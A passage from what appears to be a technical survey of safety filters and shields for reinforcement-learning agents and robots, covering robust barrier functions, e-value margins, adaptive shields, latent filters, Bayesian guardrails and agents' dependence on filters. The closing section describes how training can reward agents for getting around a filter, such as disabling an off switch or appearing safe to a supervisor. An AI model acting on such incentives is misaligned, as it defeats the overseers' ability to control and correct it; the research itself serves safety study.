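Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ are not always better. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor that had to follow a winding path that partly lay outside the corridor. They distorted the state estimate so that the robot always seemed safer than it was. With an ordinary CBF, the robot left the corridor even at an error size of 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, it stayed so close to the middle that it barely followed the path. Very large values also make the filter's output jump in response to tiny changes in the estimate, so the same sensor error causes a larger control error, which can cancel the benefit of the margin. Every ordinary CBF is also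 a robust CBF if the controls are unlimited, but this may not be true for a machine with weak motors or brakes.

Daş and colleagues let the filter adjust γ₁ and γ₂ while the robot moves. Software on their tracked robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. At every step, the filter sampled 100 states from around the estimate, within a range based on a 95% confidence interval. It calculated how much its control would vary among them, then chose the γ₁ and γ₂ that kept the possible overshoot smallest.

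In a test on a raised platform with two obstacles, the robot fell off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds when the filter lacked the robust terms. With fixed values, it stayed safe but deviated from its planned path for 35.8 seconds, compared with 16.6 seconds for the adaptive filter. Another version reduced its margins when the robot was far from the boundary but ignored changes in the uncertainty. It had performed well in simulation but broke the safety limit on the real robot, where the uncertainty varied over time. The adaptive filter can also fail, since 100 samples may miss the worst state and the true position may lie outside the confidence interval.

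### Certifying a margin from running data

Designers often don't know how large the model's error is. Trakas and colleagues published a method in October 2026 that tests possible margins while the robot is moving. Their filter uses the discrete-time CBF condition with a margin c:

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ)·h(state).

If the barrier loss after a step (how far h falls short of its predicted value) is at most the margin c, the real motion satisfied the original condition. The robot starts with a large margin, c_max, that the designer knows is sufficient. The filter then searches for smaller margins that the loss would rarely exceed.

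For each candidate margin, the filter tests the hypothesis that the loss exceeds it with a probability of at least p at every step. It measures the evidence against this hypothesis with an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An e-value works like the winnings from a series of bets against the hypothesis. In an example by Trakas and colleagues, p is 0.1 and the evidence starts at 1. Each step within the margin multiplies it by 1.05, and each step that exceeds the margin multiplies it by 0.55. If the true probability is exactly 0.1, the average factor is

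0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1,

so a true hypothesis offers no expected profit to anyone who bets against it.

If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ (Ville's inequality). For δ = 0.05, the filter certifies the margin when the evidence reaches 20, which takes 62 steps in a row without an exceedance. A single exceedance cancels the gains from about 12 steps without one. The test remains valid even if someone checks the result after every observation and stops as soon as it looks good, which would make many standard statistical tests unreliable. It also doesn't require the observations to be independent, which matters because the margin affects how the robot moves and therefore what data it collects.

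A certificate shows only that the risk was below p at some earlier time, and the robot may since have driven onto rougher ground. The filter therefore needs a bound on how much the risk could have risen since the test. If p plus this increase is within the designer's risk limit r, the filter uses the smaller margin; otherwise, it returns to c_max. It also starts new tests at regular intervals to renew the certificate. The designer still has to know a margin that always works and a limit on how quickly conditions can change.

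Trakas and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a maze 200 times for each method. They set r = 0.30, p = 0.25 and δ = 0.20 in the e-value test shown here. One of the methods they compared it with was quantile tracking, which adjusts the margin so that the loss exceeds it at a chosen rate on average over time.

| Filter | Average margin, as a share of c_max | Mission time | Steps that broke the CBF condition | Runs in which the risk exceeded r |
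|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.2 s | 55.7% | – |
| No margin | 0 | 48.7 s | 24.9% | – |
| Full margin | 1 | 54.4 s | 0% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| E-values, least cautious version | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |

The e-value method was about as fast as quantile tracking but kept the risk within the limit throughout every run. That limit, 30% per step, is very loose. Breaking the CBF condition once doesn't necessarily take the robot out of the safe set, because it may only mean that h fell faster than allowed. But the bound that Trakas and colleagues prove on the probability of leaving the safe set is δ + 1 − (1 − r)^k, where k counts the steps since a certificate first became possible. With these settings, the bound reaches 1 after five steps and then guarantees nothing. A useful guarantee for a long run would need a much lower limit, and certifying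 a margin at that level would take more data.

### Probabilities known only within bounds

Probabilistic shields can use intervals in place of margins. An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper probability instead of a single value. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the designer accepts at most 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows it.

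Brorholt and colleagues use both kinds. When the shield looks several steps ahead, the robust version calculates

P_h(s, a) = min Σ T(s, a, s′) · V_{h−1}(s′),

where the minimum covers all probabilities T that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. This is the earlier formula for a probabilistic shield, except that an imaginary opponent now picks the probabilities. The optimistic shield takes the maximum instead. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the robust shield never overstates the best achievable chance of staying safe.

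The intervals' width depends on the amount of data and the method. One method uses Hoeffding's inequality to make all the intervals correct at once with a chosen probability, say 90%. With 1,000 uncertain transitions, each interval can then have only a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so it has to be wide. After 100 attempts with 10 slips, the interval for the chance of slipping runs from just above 0 to about 32%. Even after 1,000 attempts, it extends 7 percentage points on either side of the observed rate.

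The default method in these experiments, linearly updating intervals, gives its initial guess the weight of 5 to 10 observations. If the initial interval runs from almost 0% to 100%, the same 100 attempts narrow it to about 9% to 18%. The shield can then allow more actions, but the interval is not guaranteed to contain the true probability.

Both methods can express doubt about how often a valve jams, but neither helps if the designer left jamming out of the model.

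### Shields that learn while the agent trains

In 2020, Pranger and colleagues built an early adaptive shield for traffic lights. The shield begins by treating all changes in traffic as equally likely, then counts the changes that occur and recomputes itself at regular intervals. To keep the calculation manageable, it groups all queues above a certain length into one state, and splits that state if traffic often reaches it. It balances traffic flow against a penalty for overruling the controller, so it does not enforce a limit on the probability of an accident.

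In August 2026, Brorholt and colleagues applied the idea to safety limits and to agents that are still learning. The agent trains as usual while a program counts the outcomes of its actions and, by default, recalculates the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes. They tried 21 configurations on five small simulated tasks, with 100 runs of each.

In most tasks, the adaptive shield allowed about as many safety violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. It helped most in the gravity-well task, where the unshielded agent learned a policy that crashed in 99.2% of episodes because the rewards near the well were so attractive, even though each crash carried a penalty. The adaptive shield reduced the crash rate to about 4%, but, as the earlier comparison showed, the agent also collected much less reward than it safely could have.

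At first, the robust shield has no data, so every action looks too risky. Its fallback rule then allows only the actions closest to the safest one. The first update changes the shield so much that the agent effectively faces a new environment, and in three tasks the agent's reward dropped for a while. In the aircraft task, the shield relied on the fallback rule for much longer, because learning how the other plane moves takes more data than learning where a fixed obstacle is.

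A cautious shield can also block the actions that would show it is too cautious. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps, when it explores by picking at random from all actions. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. This kept the agent from finding better routes in the gravity task and in another task where an ant had to get past a predator.

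The remedy weakens the shield's protection because the agent chooses about five actions in a 100-step episode without any filter. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine any of these actions could cause the accident the shield is meant to prevent. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter, or directing the random choices towards actions with little data. Either change would still expose the agent to unmeasured risks.

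Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In the ant's task, the final policy failed 9.7% of the time with updates every 250 episodes and 4.5% with updates every 1,000, and the more frequent updates also led to a much lower reward. But in a task with sinkholes, more frequent updates raised the reward. An early update may commit the agent to a route that looks good only because the data are sparse.

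Better probabilities also can't make up for a lookahead that is too short. In one task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the dangerous road and failed 40.1% of the time. When it looked at least 100 steps ahead, the agent never failed. In the gravity task, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut failures from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

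### World models learned from camera images

All these filters rely on engineers to choose the variables that describe the state, which is very difficult for some failures. For example, a robot that handles an open bag should not spill what is inside, but no short list of positions and speeds describes a soft bag and its contents. *Latent safety filters* instead learn the description from camera images.

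*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced the approach. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, which had 544 entries in one of the experiments. Another network, f, predicts the next latent state for any action. A classifier ℓ gives each latent state a score, which is negative for failures. The filter then performs reachability analysis on these predictions. In its basic form, the calculation looks for a function V that satisfies

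V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(f(z, a))}.

As in ordinary reachability analysis, V(z) is the lowest future score under the best possible actions. No grid can cover 544 dimensions, so the filter has to approximate V. Training this approximation also produces a fallback policy meant to keep V high.

The encoder, the predictions, the classifier and V are all learned, so the filter does not provably keep the robot safe. Its errors also tend to be dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) found that the world model hallucinates in situations unlike its training data. In one example, the model predicted that a robot would jump instantly from near a failure to a safe place. The filter looks for the action with the best predicted future, so one such impossible escape is enough to make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable. The filter can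 therefore miss even failures that were in its training data.

The remedy is for the filter to check how familiar a situation is before relying on the world model's prediction. One common method is to train several networks on the same data and compare their predictions. If the predictions differ widely, the data probably did not cover the situation. An uncertainty-aware filter treats such unfamiliar states as failures too, so its fallback policy steers the robot away from them as well as from known hazards.

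The designer has to choose how much uncertainty the filter allows. A strict threshold confines the robot to situations it has already seen, the same problem that Brorholt and colleagues found in adaptive shields. A loose threshold lets the filter accept some escapes that the model hallucinated. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, and the filter would then count their agreement as low uncertainty.

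*AnySafe* (2025) lets users correct the specification without retraining the filter. Earlier latent filters fixed the definition of failure during training. *AnySafe* instead picks images at random from the world model's training data and trains the filter to avoid whatever each one shows. At runtime, a user provides an image of a situation to avoid, and the filter treats a latent state as a failure if its similarity to the image's latent state exceeds a calibrated threshold. The method still depends on what the encoder can distinguish. If the encoder gives a full cup and an empty one almost the same latent state, a user can't provide an image that makes the filter keep only the full one upright.

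### A guardrail that weighs many theories

The broadest proposal is to estimate how dangerous an action would be under every plausible world model, instead of searching for one good model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee whose members each have a theory of the world that fits the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule the member who correctly predicts a disaster, while always following the most pessimistic member is safe but may block every action.

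Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory by its plausibility. They start with a prior probability for every theory τ and update it with the data D using Bayes' rule, so that

P(τ | D) is proportional to P(τ) · P(D | τ).

The result is the theory's posterior probability. For each proposed action, the guardrail multiplies every theory's posterior by the probability of harm that the theory predicts. It selects the theory with the largest product, which is cautious but still plausible, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate of the risk. An example with three theories shows how this differs from taking an average:

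| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 20% | 0.060 |
| C | 0.1 | 50% | 0.050 |

The guardrail selects theory B and estimates the risk at 20%, while the weighted average is 11.6%. If the designer accepts risks of up to 15%, this guardrail blocks the action, but one that used the average would allow it.

If the true theory has the highest posterior, this estimate is at least as high as the true harm probability. The selected theory has the largest product of posterior and harm probability, so the true theory's product is no larger. Replacing the selected theory's posterior with the true theory's, which is at least as high, cannot lower the selected theory's product, so the inequality still holds. Both products now contain the true theory's posterior, and dividing by it shows that the true harm probability is at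 most the selected theory's.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory will eventually have the highest posterior and keep it if the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the theories are distinct and countable (one could number them), and the true theory has a prior above zero. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed. If theory C in the table is true, the action has a 50% chance of causing harm, and the guardrail's estimate of 20% is too low.

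An agent's observations are usually not independent, because what it does now affects what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for this case that hold only with a chosen probability. The bounds rely on Ville's inequality, the theorem behind e-values, which implies that the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guardrail can therefore bound the probability of harm by the highest value predicted by any theory whose posterior is at or above that level.

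If the true theory had a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, the level is 0.05%. All three theories in the table are above it, so the guardrail estimates the risk at 50%, which is high enough whichever of them is true. But the designer has to guess how low the true theory's prior might be. With millions of theories, most priors must be tiny, so the guardrail has to consider theories that the data have almost ruled out. If one of them predicts harm from every action, the guardrail blocks every action.

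The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among those considered. If it isn't, and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories that best predict the observations overall. Such a theory may predict ordinary days almost perfectly and still be wrong about a rare disaster. For example, a theory of the water tank that leaves out jammed valves would fit years of records in which no valve jammed.

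Computing exact posteriors over a rich set of theories is not feasible, so a real guardrail would have to approximate them, and the proofs do not cover the approximation error. The developer doesn't have to write down a definition of harm, but the guardrail needs some source of information about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that source to future work.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the limits of modelling

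Bengio and colleagues see their guardrail as part of a larger programme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). As they summarise it, the programme has three components:

- A world model, which may be a probability distribution over many hypotheses.
- A safety specification, which defines the unacceptable states of the world.
- A verifier, which checks whether an action or a policy would violate the specification.

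A shield for a water tank has the same components. The programme would extend them to AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Its advocates argue that tests cannot provide the necessary assurance, because nobody can test a system in every situation and passing some tests guarantees nothing about untested situations. They also point out that current deep-learning systems do not reliably act as their designers intend, and that engineers in other safety-critical fields already work with quantitative guarantees. People can also read and dispute an explicit world model's assumptions, and observations can expose its errors, as with the tank.

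Sceptics can reply that an adequate model of the physical and social world is out of reach. To predict whether an email will do harm, a verifier may need information about who will read it, what they already believe and what they will do next. Small mistakes, such as mixing up two people called Bob, can matter a great deal. A proof based on a poor model might even make matters worse if people give the agent more freedom because of it.

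A filter's model doesn't have to predict everything if a few variables determine whether harm occurs. The tank's shield works without a model of the heater, and Tether tracks labels on secret data without a model of the people who might read it. This argument is much less convincing for an agent that gives medical advice or negotiates a contract, where the harm depends on what the words mean and how someone reacts to them.

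The model can also represent its own uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees that are only probabilistic or that hold only in the limit of unlimited data. In the approach of Bengio and colleagues, people could even write the specification in ordinary language, and the posterior would cover its possible meanings. But the difficulty then lies in choosing the theories and priors. A narrow set of theories may exclude the true one, while a very broad set may make the guardrail too cautious to be useful.

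Designers can also limit what the agent can do, for example with a sandbox, so that the verifier has less to predict. This is probably the most practical answer, but it rules out some of the open-ended work people want such agents for.

Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether and how the programme can be realised. The filters built in 2026 that have formal proofs follow the same plan on a much smaller scale. The proofs for Tether and ActGov cover only a small, fixed vocabulary for describing tool calls, and Brorholt and colleagues' largest task has 2,000 states.

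## Whether agents trained with a filter come to depend on it

Any filter may fail because its rules don't load, a sensor gives it wrong readings, or someone switches it off. How the agent then behaves depends on what it learned while the filter was working. An agent depends on its filter if removing the filter makes it less safe or less successful. Experiments have found strong dependence in some agents and none in others, and much of the difference comes from how the training program treats actions that the filter replaced.

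### What the agent learns from a replaced action

Suppose the water tank stands at 95 litres with its valve shut, and the agent proposes to open it. A post-shield keeps the valve shut instead, and the environment returns a reward. The training program credits that reward to the executed action, "keep it shut". The designer still has to decide what to record for the proposal, "open". Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options:

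- The program gives the proposal a negative reward, so the agent learns that opening the valve at this level is a bad idea, although the tank never overflowed.
- The program gives the proposal the same reward as the action that replaced it.

Under the second option, "open" and "keep it shut" always have the same outcome at 95 litres, so the agent learns to value them equally and may settle on either. This is harmless while the shield runs, and as Alshiekh and colleagues point out, the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions. Without the shield, opening the valve at this level could make the tank overflow.

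Punishment teaches some caution, but the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, for example in states the agent rarely visits and may have learned little about. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training under both options. A pre-shield doesn't solve the problem either, because it never offers the agent a forbidden action, so the agent gets no evidence about what that action would do.

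### Docking a spacecraft with and without the filter

The main early experiment on dependence is by Hamilton and colleagues, who trained 880 agents, ten in each of 88 set-ups. Each of the ten had a different random seed, which determines the random numbers used in training, so agents in the same set-up differ only by chance. They then tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

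In the docking tasks, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. Some filters were Simplex filters and others used barrier functions. Each type came in two versions, one with a safe set computed in advance and one that simulated a backup controller. Unpenalised agents received the ordinary reward after an override, which is the second option above. Penalised agents lost 0.001 points for each step on which the filter intervened.

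The table shows the results for docking in two dimensions with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning algorithm. The last column is the average number of violations divided by the average flight length.

| Filter in training | Penalty | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over a speed limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, safe set computed in advance | No | 85% | 83% | 67% |
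| Simplex, safe set computed in advance | Yes | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Simplex, simulated backup | No | 92% | 34% | 84% |
| Simplex, simulated backup | Yes | 73% | 46% | 36% |
| Barrier, safe set computed in advance | No | 96% | 23% | 92% |
| Barrier, safe set computed in advance | Yes | 93% | 80% | 39% |
| Barrier, simulated backup | No | 96% | 19% | 93% |
| Barrier, simulated backup | Yes | 95% | 77% | 43% |

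With three of the four filters, unpenalised agents docked far less often once the filter was off. The penalty reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. The agents in the top row docked almost as often without the filter but were speeding for two-thirds of the flight, so success alone is a poor measure of dependence.

The results varied between tasks. In three-dimensional docking with the Simplex filter that simulated its backup, penalised agents did no worse without the filter, docking in 92% of flights compared with 89% with it. Unpenalised agents docked in 44% without it and 50% with it. In the simpler task of balancing a pendulum, PPO agents trained with either reward scheme succeeded every time, with or without the filter.

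The penalty may have been too small in some cases. Docking earned 1 point. The penalised agents in the fourth row of the table still triggered about 108 overrides per flight with the filter on, and lost only about 0.11 points for them.

Chance also played a large part. Agents in the same set-up often differed, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the seed determines whether a particular agent becomes dependent. Four control groups of ten agents trained without a filter but with penalties for breaking the speed limits. Their training was apparently identical, yet the groups' docking rates without a filter ranged from 68% to 93%. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 96% to 19%.

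These control groups exceeded a speed limit on fewer than 0.2% of steps. Hamilton and colleagues therefore recommend training with penalties and no filter where violations during training are acceptable, as in a simulator, and with both penalties and a filter where violations are not acceptable. They found the Simplex filter with a precomputed safe set least likely to create dependence. A Simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent explores more for itself than it does with a barrier filter, which starts correcting it earlier.

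They also tried recording the filter's action as if the agent had proposed it. With PPO this failed badly. Agents almost never docked, and in the pendulum task they lasted all 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that algorithms like PPO learn from actions chosen by their current policy, so the program has to record the original proposal. Algorithms that can learn from other policies' actions may treat the filter as an expert to imitate.

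### Many proposals with one outcome

An agent may never correct an unsafe proposal, because the filter can give different unsafe proposals the same outcome. When the robot approaching the wall is 2 metres away, the CBF filter caps its speed at 1 metre per second. Proposals of 1.5, 3 and 10 metres per second all become 1, so they lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. It occurs whenever a filter replaces unsafe proposals with the closest safe action.

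Many learning programs have an actor, which is the agent's policy, and a critic, which estimates the return from each action. Training shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly. An accurate critic gives the same rating to every proposal above 1 metre per second, so training doesn't move the actor back towards lower speeds. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the critic's ratings are flat in this way for any convex set of safe actions. When actions have several dimensions, the flat region can also keep the agent from finding the best safe action, so aliasing can reduce performance even while the filter is on.

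One possible solution is to make the filter part of the agent's policy. The training program can then calculate how the executed action changes with the proposal, which it can't do when the filter is part of the environment. But if the robot changes its proposed speed from 1.5 to 1.4, the executed speed is still 1. The calculated effect is zero, so the actor again gets no training signal to change its proposal.

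Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or placed inside the policy. For one class of algorithms, whose policies choose actions at random and whose critics rate only states, the two arrangements produce identical updates. They compared the arrangements on four simulated tasks: a pendulum, a quadrotor, navigation among obstacles and the management of a building's energy use. With an algorithm whose policy is deterministic, treating the filter as part of the environment usually worked better, and several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge. This is probably because a learned critic is never perfectly flat, so its errors can leave a slope for the actor to follow, whereas the derivative through a filter inside the policy is exactly zero however long training lasts.

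If the penalty grows with the size of the correction, the agent's reward again depends on how far its proposal exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 metre per second and the penalty is the squared difference between the proposed and executed speeds. The penalty is then 0.25 for a proposal of 1.5 metres per second and 4 for a proposal of 3, so the agent does better as its proposals get closer to the limit. A fixed penalty like that of Hamilton and colleagues is the same for both proposals, so the agent gains only by finding a safe action.

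With such corrections, putting the filter inside the policy worked as well as the alternative or better, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. Penalties slightly lowered the returns of the algorithm with a random policy in the navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles.

### How strong the penalty must be

In theory, any positive penalty on corrections means that the best policy never triggers an override. If the filter would replace the agent's proposed action with another, the agent can propose the replacement itself and get the same outcome without the penalty. But training may stop before the agent learns this policy, and a small penalty pushes it only weakly in that direction.

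Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested different penalties on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. A predictive filter kept the drone within a space 5% smaller than the path, so it could not follow the path exactly. The penalty was the squared size of the filter's correction multiplied by a weight. They trained five agents for each weight. The highest possible return was 250.

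| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Agents trained with a weight of 1 performed best with the filter but lost 85% of their return without it. Someone who chose the weight by testing only the filtered system would therefore pick a highly dependent agent. A weight of 10 avoided most of this dependence and lowered the filtered return by less than 2%, though the unfiltered results at that weight still varied widely.

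An agent can earn a high return without the filter and still be unsafe. All the agents broke the limits once the filter was off, although those trained with larger penalties did so less often. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter, even from agents trained with penalties.

They still favour training with a filter because agents that trained with one broke the limits on about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% for agents that trained without one. The agents that trained with a filter also learned much faster. In flights with a real quadrotor and the filter on, the best of them earned 20% more reward than an agent that had trained with neither a filter nor penalties.

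### Training an agent to be safe without its filter

Cao and Borrelli use the filter only during training in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (October 2026). Their method teaches a neural network to drive a simulated racing car by imitating an expert program. After each training step that brings the network closer to the expert, the method takes up to eight steps that move the network's actions towards the nearest ones the filter would accept. The filter recalculates these targets before each of those steps. Once trained, the network drives without the filter.

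In tests, the networks controlled the car without a filter from 120 starting positions per seed. An episode counted as a violation if the car left the track or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

| Training | Episodes with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitating the expert with a filter | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitation plus a safety penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
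| Alternating imitation and safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The result in the second row is possible even though the expert never left the track when it drove with the filter, because a network copies its examples imperfectly. Imitation training treats an error towards the edge of the track the same as an equally large error away from it. Only errors towards the edge are dangerous, and the safety steps correct only those.

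Cao and Borrelli prove that under certain conditions the network's actions become safe in all the states used for training. These conditions did not hold in the racing task, where the filter corrected the action in only 6% to 7.5% of the states in the safety steps. The improvement came from the data instead. During training, the network drove the car part of the time, and the expert supplied the right action for each state it reached. A safer network visited different states and so collected better examples. New networks trained by plain imitation on data from a run with safety steps had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 31% for networks trained on data from a run without them.

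The method reduces dependence on the filter but requires more resources for training. It provides no guarantee for states outside the training data, and Cao and Borrelli still consider a runtime filter a sensible fallback.

### If the filter stays in place

Dependence would not matter if the filter were always there and always right. Oh and colleagues prove that in this case training with a filter does not reduce an agent's performance in the long run. Their proof requires a perfect filter, which overrides a proposed action only if it could take the system out of the largest possible safe set.

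Let V(s′) be the value of the next state s′, meaning the best return the agent can expect from there. With the filter φ in place, the agent looks for the proposal a that maximises

r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E[V(s′)],

where E is the expected value after the filter's action φ(s, a). Every proposal results in a safe action, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Choosing among all proposals therefore gives the same maximum as choosing among safe actions only. It follows that the best policy behind the filter earns as much as the best policy that never takes an unsafe action. A policy within ε of the best return behind the filter is also within ε of the best safe return.

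Like the guarantee of safety during training, the theorem assumes a perfect filter, a start in the safe set and an unchanging environment. It also assumes bounded rewards, a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind and explores enough with the filter in place, and an agent that keeps the same filter after training.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in two tasks, using five seeds for each method. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly along a circle inside a wall. One filter simulated the fallback before each action and accepted the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. No violations occurred with this filter in either task. The other filter used a neural network to estimate which states were safe, and errors in that estimate let some violations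 through, though fewer than with two common methods that use no filter. With either filter, the agents earned at least as much reward as those trained by the two unfiltered methods.

The theorem describes only the end result of learning, so it is consistent with the experiments in which penalties improved performance. Action aliasing can slow learning or stop it early, and then a penalty helps even if the filter is perfect.

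The proof also shows why an agent can easily come to depend on the filter. If the filter turns several proposals into the same safe action, they are all equally good, including the unsafe ones. The theorem guarantees that the executed actions will be as good as possible but places no requirement on what the agent proposes.

### No second defence where the model is wrong

A perfect filter has to be based on the true behaviour of the environment, so the theorem does not apply when the world model is wrong. An agent that never learned caution then cannot prevent the harm the filter misses, some of which a cautious agent could prevent.

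A dependent agent also gives the filter more opportunities to fail. In the docking experiment, unpenalised agents behind the Simplex filter with a precomputed safe set triggered 242 overrides per flight, while penalised agents triggered about one. If an error in the model made the filter miss one unsafe proposal in a thousand, at random, the chance of at least one miss during a flight would be 1 − 0.999²⁴², or about 21%, for the unpenalised agents and about 0.1% for the penalised ones. Auto GCAS also has few opportunities to fail, because it rarely has to act.

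Real errors are seldom random, however. An agent trained to avoid overrides learns where the filter draws the line, and if the line is in the wrong place, the agent learns the mistake too. Consider three agents for the robot that drifts towards a line at 0.2 metres per second, behind a filter that ignores the drift and limits its speed to 0.5h, where h is the distance to the line:

- One always proposes full speed. The filter slows it down, but the drift carries it up to 0.4 metres past the line.
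- Another has learned from penalties to propose exactly 0.5h. It never triggers an override and no longer needs the filter, but it also ends up 0.4 metres past the line.
- The third has learned to keep half a metre away and proposes 0.5(h − 0.5). The drift pushes it closer than it intended, but it comes to rest 0.1 metres before the line.

Only the third agent provides a second defence against this error. The second agent would help if the filter failed to load, since it behaves the same way without the filter. Cao and Borrelli's method has the same limitation as penalties for overrides, because the filter's predictions determine which actions the network learns to avoid.

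An agent needs another source of information to learn to avoid dangers that its filter misses. Training could provide it by penalising actual violations as well as overrides, in a simulator that includes effects missing from the filter's model. If the simulated floor slopes, the robot will sometimes cross the line despite the filter, and the agent can learn to stay farther away. The agent can't learn this if the simulator and the filter share the same model, as they do in the grid worlds of MiniGridSafe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the simulated drone's dynamics and added noise during training to prepare their agents for flights with a real quadrotor. The same technique could expose an agent to errors in its filter's model.

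Developers can test for both problems in simulation. They can turn the filter off to see whether the agent depends on it, and give the filter a deliberately wrong world model to see whether the agent's own caution makes up for the error.

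## Whether agents learn to get around a filter

An agent that depends on its filter keeps proposing unsafe actions because overrides barely reduce its reward. When overrides do reduce reward, training can teach the agent to avoid them. The simplest way is to propose safe actions, which is what designers want. But an agent can also avoid overrides by moving to situations where the filter blocks less, or by proposing unsafe actions that the filter fails to block. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the learning algorithm determines which of these responses training can favour.

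### Actions that depend on both the policy and the filter

Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process (MDP), adds one function to an ordinary MDP. The function P_A(a | π, s) gives the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without a filter, this is the probability that the policy proposes a. A filter reduces it to zero for every action that the filter always blocks.

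The function can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as the action it currently proposes. The model therefore covers both ordinary filters and a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulator, or inspects its neural network, before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt describe two incentives that training can create in such a process:

- An *adversarial state incentive* favours policies that change the state of the world so that the filter restricts them less, for example by disabling an off switch.
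- An *adversarial policy incentive* favours policies that avoid an override at the current step, through what they propose or how they appear to a supervisor.

Neither incentive has to cause harm. For example, a robot is responding to the policy incentive when it stops proposing unsafe speeds because the filter would block them. Calling something an incentive means that training rewards it, not that the agent wants it.

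### Four objectives that come apart

In an ordinary MDP, the standard objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to the same best policies. Langlois and Everitt prove that this is no longer true when a filter can change the executed action.

Reward maximisation compares whole policies by the total reward they earn. Evolution strategies do this by making random changes to a policy and keeping those that help. Because the reward comes from the executed actions, this produces the best policy given the filter, and both incentives are present.

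Q-learning instead estimates Q(s, a), the return from executing action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward and the maximum covers every action a′ in the next state s′, including actions the filter would block. The function P_A does not appear in the equation. The solution is therefore the best policy for a world without the filter, and neither incentive is present.

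A related algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the next action. With a filter, the next action could be the one the agent's policy selects or the one the environment receives. Langlois and Everitt call the first version Virtual Sarsa and the second Empirical Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but chooses the current action as if nothing could override it, so it has only the state incentive. In some environments, Empirical Sarsa's equations have no solution.

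| Objective | Algorithm | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Policy value, using the agent's own next action | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Policy value, using the executed next action | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had linked the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or can learn about another one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but still ignores the filter.

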